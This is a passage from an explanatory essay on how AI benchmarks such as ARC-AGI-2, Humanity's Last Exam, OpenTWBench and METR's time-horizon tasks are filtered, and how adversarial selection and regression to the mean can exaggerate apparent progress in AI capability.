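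That removal was a form of adversarial filtering against the programs of 2020, but it applied only to old tasks. In the technical report *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the rest of the selection as human testing. They collected newly written tasks and unused ones from earlier versions, and a task advanced if at least two people solved all or part of it within two tries. They then removed tasks that were too similar and divided the rest into three evaluation sets that were equally difficult for people.

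AI still influenced the design of ARC-AGI-2, because ARC Prize studied where reasoning models failed and wrote new tasks to exploit those weaknesses. Its web page for the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2*, also mentions "existing AI testing", but as a way of making the three sets comparable.

One of ARC Prize's own estimates suggests more selection than these rules describe. If 49% of the tasks behind o3-preview's 75.7% score were open to brute force and it solved all of them, it would still have solved about 52% of the rest. Yet ARC Prize used old tasks carried over into ARC-AGI-2 to estimate that o3-preview would score only about 4%. The carried-over tasks must therefore have been much harder for o3-preview than a random sample of what the 2020 filter left. A preference for complex tasks or an undocumented check against newer models could explain this. The estimate was provisional, and ARC Prize didn't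 explain in its announcement how many tasks it used or how it chose them.

When ARC-AGI-2 launched, GPT-4.5 scored 0% on it and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.3%. The winners of ARC Prize's 2024 contest scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By May 2025, the released version of o3 had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam treat small changes near zero in much the same way.

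### Chollet's defence

Chollet has a principled reason for choosing tasks this way. He associates artificial general intelligence (AGI) with learning new skills efficiently, so solving a task by trying millions of combinations is not evidence of progress towards it. Simple search programs could together solve about half of the first version's private tasks in 2020, while GPT-4o managed 5% in 2024. Tasks that such programs can solve reward computing power, and keeping them would have left less of the score to measure anything else.

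ARC Prize's guiding rule is "easy for humans, hard for AI", so a failure on one of its tasks reveals more about a model than a failure on an HLE question. One HLE question asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and a model that gets it wrong may simply lack a fact. An ARC task requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and people took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one. A model that was trained on far more text than any person has read and still fails must lack some ability that people have. The types of task it fails help to identify that ability. ARC Prize found that models could apply a single overall rule but struggled when several rules interacted, when context determined which rule applied, or when a shape stood for something else.

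This also gives Chollet an answer to Bowman's objection that a patient team can always find enough failures to fill a test. Chollet measures progress toward AGI by whether people can still find such failures. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he writes that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". On this view, each new version of the test is another attempt to find such tasks, and an attempt could eventually fail.

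The main objection is that the standard changes as models improve. After o3's result, ARC Prize asked the public which features would make new tasks harder for o3. If designers keep choosing tasks that the latest models cannot do, scores on each new version will start near zero whether AI has closed a tenth of the gap with people or nine-tenths. A machine could also outperform people at nearly everything and still fail to meet Chollet's definition because of one unusual family of puzzles. The comparison is also one-sided, since many tasks are easy for computers and hard for people, yet nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

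In ARC Prize's favour, work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, well before reasoning models existed, so its designers did not build all of it around those models. The low launch scores are good evidence that a gap existed in early 2025, but weak evidence of its size. To judge the size, it would be more useful to know how much effort designers need to find each new set of failures, which a score does not include.

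### What the human scores mean

ARC Prize selected tasks that people could solve and that were difficult for AI. Its launch table lists a "human panel" at 100%, which means that at least two people solved each task, though not necessarily the same two. For the private tasks of the first version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) instead reports the scores of two individuals, 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2's requirement that at least two people solve each task is easy to meet, because about nine or ten people tried a typical task. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task, at least two out of nine will solve it 23% of the time. Some tasks that hardly anyone can do will therefore be included, with a recorded success rate of at least two in nine. This selection makes the recorded human success rate higher than a new group would achieve on the same tasks, just as filtering against a model makes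 that model look worse.

ARC Prize has published four different human averages, which count different things:

| Average | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 60% | The average for the human panel in the launch table, published before testing ended in May 2025 |
| 62% | All 13,405 attempts at test grids, including tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 66% | Attempts at test grids, apparently after selection |
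| 75% | The success rate for each task, averaged over tasks |

The rise from 62% to 66% is what we would expect from dropping tasks that few people solved. The data repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, gives 66% specifically for the public evaluation tasks. Different ways of averaging could explain the gap between 66% and 75%. Suppose 5 out of 10 people solve one task and 2 out of 2 solve another. Overall, 7 of 12 attempts succeed, or 58%, but the average of the two tasks' success rates is 75%.

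A model's score is better compared with 60% to 66% than with 100%, because that range is much closer to an average person's performance. It may still be low for a person who tries hard. Participants earned $5 for each task they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to skip difficult tasks, and Chollet and colleagues counted a task as attempted if a person viewed it for more than five seconds.

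## Do fast gains on a filtered benchmark show fast progress in AI?

Suppose that, in a pool of 1,000 items, a model always solves 600, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the remaining 200, so it scores about 70%. A team runs the model once and keeps only the items it gets wrong, which are the 200 it never solves and about 100 of the uncertain ones. The model has scored 0% on these 300 items. If the team runs it on them again, it will solve about 50 of the uncertain ones and score about 17%, although the model has not changed. Items picked for a bad result that was partly due to chance tend to give better results when tried again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

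Now suppose a successor solves all 200 uncertain items and 50 of the hard ones. It scores 85% on the pool, a gain of 15 points. On the filtered test it scores 50%, and a reader who remembers the 0% will think that progress has been much faster. The table gives expected scores in per cent:

| Test | Old model when filtered | Old model, retested | Successor | Gain over retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
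| Whole pool | 70 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| Items failed once (about 300) | 0 | 17 | 50 | 33 |
| Items failed five times out of five (about 206) | 0 | 1.5 | 27 | 26 |

Chance accounts for 17 of the 50 points. The other 33 reflect real improvement, which would be only 15 points on the unfiltered benchmark. The gain is larger on the filtered benchmark because removing the 600 easy items makes each remaining item count for more.

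The last row shows that a team can remove most of the effect of chance by testing the model on each item five times and keeping only the items it fails every time. The model has only a 1 in 32 chance of failing an uncertain item five times in a row, so about six of the 200 remain, and the unchanged model scores about 1.5% on a retest. The successor's gain still looks larger than it did on the pool, because repeated tries don't restore the easy items that filtering removed.

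Any gain in percentage points depends on the mix of items, so the 15 points are not the true speed of progress either. If the team had written another 1,000 easy items, the same improvement would have added 7.5 points. Filtering changes the mix in a way that makes gains look bigger.

A model that makes different mistakes, like model B in the earlier example, can benefit even more. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, a 2026 blog post by shash42, gives the limiting case. If a test keeps only the 30% of items that one model got wrong, an equally able model with independent errors would score 70%. As shash42 points out, real models' errors are not independent, and many of the discarded items may be easier for all current models.

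The available data support that caution. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also has real data resembling the example's three groups. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, removing the tasks it solved in one run and retesting it on the others would give a success rate of 17%, as in the example. If its success rates on the mixed tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the retest would give 11%.

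### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that someone of ability θ solves an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test takers. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. With a set to 1, a model that starts two units below an item's difficulty and gains two units of ability goes from 12% to 50%, a rise of 38 points. If it starts two units above, the same gain in ability takes it from 88% to 98%, a rise of only 10 points.

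The theory also gives a good reason to choose hard items. The information an item provides about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 50%. An item that a model solves half the time gives about five times as much information as one it solves 95% of the time. Adaptive exams use this principle to choose each candidate's next question. This works because the examiners have already estimated the questions' difficulty from other people's answers.

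A filtered benchmark often lacks that separation. In the example, the uncertain items have a difficulty equal to the model's ability. But the team kept only the ones the model happened to fail, so an estimate based on the same answers will overstate their difficulty. The team also cannot estimate the filter model's ability from those answers, because no finite θ fits a score of zero. The team can avoid the problem by choosing items on one set of runs and measuring on another, or by fitting the formula to the whole pool, including the items it later discards.

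*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) presents a correction that calculates a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty and then weights the levels as in the original pool. In the example, the successor solves all the easy and uncertain items and a quarter of the hard ones, so weights of 60%, 20% and 20% give its accuracy on the original pool, 85%. The method requires sound difficulty estimates and a known or assumed accuracy on the easy items that the test no longer contains.

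*Is Your Benchmark Truly Adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvScore, which uses human answers to rate a dataset by the performance gap between people and models. The score also accounts for poorly written items. Researchers can recalculate it as models improve to see whether a dataset that was once hard for models still is.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same kind of formula to whole benchmarks. It gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, so a test that is hard for every model does not by itself make models look weak, and a steep rise in scores on it doesn't necessarily count as a large gain in ability. But the index uses total scores and has no term for a penalty that affects only the model used as a filter, like the one Phang and colleagues found. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that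 the index's scale is harder to interpret than METR's because it isn't anchored to human performance.

### Tests with a lighter filter

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), allows a direct check on how filtering changes scores. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. The researchers ran seven models with downloadable weights on 2,665 questions and dropped the 969 that all seven answered correctly. To see how filtering affects a model that wasn't used to select the questions, they repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh on the questions that remained.

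The first two columns below come from that experiment, for the six models that Huang and colleagues list. The last gives the same models' scores on the published test, which they helped to filter. All figures are in per cent:

| Model | All questions | Filtered without this model | Filtered with this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9 | 61.3 | 59.0 |
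| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 54.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 46.9 |

Filtering lowered the scores of models not used as filters by 8 to 15 points. Models used as filters lost a further 0.8 to 6 points. Llama had the largest additional loss because it alone had missed 191 questions, which entered the test only when it was a filter. Huang and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same throughout, although Nemotron and Gemma-3 swapped places in the held-out results by 0.2 points, too small a difference to be meaningful.

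Discarding only the questions that every model in a filtering panel can answer creates little unfairness between models, but it still exaggerates their differences. Mistral's lead over Llama grew from 17.7 points on all the questions to 27.7 on the published ones, only because the number of questions fell from 2,665 to 1,696. When a model already solves all the discarded questions, filtering multiplies any further gain by the same factor of 1.57.

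A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the published set, which implies that it solved about 95% of the discarded questions. Those questions were therefore easy in general, not just for the seven models used as filters. The published set also ranks models in a similar order to the team's unfiltered collection of national exam questions, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 107 models and 0.89 among the 20 that did best on the exams. The two tests cover different subjects, so this is only indirect evidence that filtering preserved the order.

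The panel of seven models used to filter the questions scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the published test. Seven weeks after the team finalized the panel, 22 of the 108 models on its leaderboard scored above that range, the best at 91.6%. These higher scores don't show seven weeks of progress, because the panel contained only open-weight models and the top three places were held by Google's Gemini models, which were never on it. If the leader also solves all the discarded questions, its 17-point lead over Mistral, the panel's top scorer, would be about 11 points on the full set.

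Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, used a similar rule for CritPt, a test of research-level physics. It dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models solve all 30 dropped questions, the gap on the full test is about 6 points, compared with 11 on the remaining 40.

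Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, shows that a filter may do little to exclude questions that models usually answer correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted simple questions that frontier models sometimes get wrong. They gave each candidate question four times to each of five models, and it qualified if any model failed even once. A question that every model answers correctly 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of passing that filter, because it is tried 20 times. The final test has 544 questions, in groups of four built around questions that qualified.

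At launch, the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. These scores don't necessarily show rapid progress since the filtering in May and June. Although the test came from questions that models had missed, they may already have been able to answer most of them. Kelly and colleagues set out to measure occasional errors, and when they required a correct answer every time, across repeated runs and close variants, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

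### From near zero to near the top

Humanity's Last Exam had a much stricter filter, yet regression to the mean can explain little of the later rise in scores. The launch scores of 3% to 8% that Phan and colleagues reported already came from retests, and models left out of the filtering did about as well as the best model used in it. By early 2026, the top scores on the original text-only questions were around 40%. Chance variation on a retest or a different pattern of errors could not plausibly add 30 points, so most of that gain must come from better models, including any that had learned the published answers.

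The size of the gain in broader terms is much less clear. The models had failed on about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts. If each attempt had been a separate question and scores on the other questions had not changed, a 32-point rise on the failed questions would have been a 6-point rise across all 70,000. This is only a rough estimate, because contributors reworked many questions and reviewers then chose among those that passed the filter.

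In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from the original organisers, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%. Part of the difference from 40% must be due to the change in questions. Zhai and colleagues' corrections alone had raised scores by 8 to 12 points. The new version is also split evenly between reasoning questions, on which Opus 5.5 scored 78%, and knowledge questions, on which it scored 58%.

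OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC Prize verified the later score, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The average human participant scored well below that, at 60% to 66%. Chance selection is an even weaker explanation here, because ARC Prize chose tasks mainly by human results, and very different models all scored close to zero at launch. But the designers had aimed the test at the weaknesses of reasoning models, so the rise doesn't measure progress made before 2025.

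ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The choice of setup can therefore change a score by about 30 points and reverse the order of the two leading models. Even the standard-setup scores are a large gain for eight months.

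Filtered tests may stay useful for longer than steep rises like these suggest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated, judging by the gaps between the top five models. Older tests and smaller tests were more likely to be saturated, while keeping the questions private made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that expert and adversarial design may help a test last, and name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard among those that had held up.

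However, they did not compare filtered tests with unfiltered ones, and the expert-written tests in their sample differed in age from the rest. Their suggestion is still plausible because removing easy items spreads out models' scores, as happened in the Taiwanese data. The wider spread makes progress look faster and also keeps a test useful for longer.

### Measuring against human time

Kwa and colleagues at METR developed another measure, the time horizon, partly because of filtering. They object that benchmark builders often select tasks that are harder for models than for people, which biases the comparison with human performance, citing HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

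They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then fitted

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, t is the time that successful people took, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's horizon. The formula has the same form as the earlier one, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. The important change is that difficulty comes from people's times, so a model's unlucky failures cannot make a task look harder.

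The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. This is strong evidence of fast progress on such tasks, and it does not depend on a test starting at zero. Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that its builders checked for clarity but did not filter by model failures. The horizon doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. So an unfiltered test can show an even steeper rise, though the researchers suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for the easier problems.

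The time a task takes humans is not a perfect measure of its difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

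By 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy, the same problem that leads others to filter. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Having too few hard tasks makes the later part of a rise difficult to measure, which is a different problem from a filtered test's exaggeration of the early part.

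METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Fast gains on tasks that a program can score, whether or not they were filtered, are therefore weak evidence of equally fast gains on work that takes judgment to assess.
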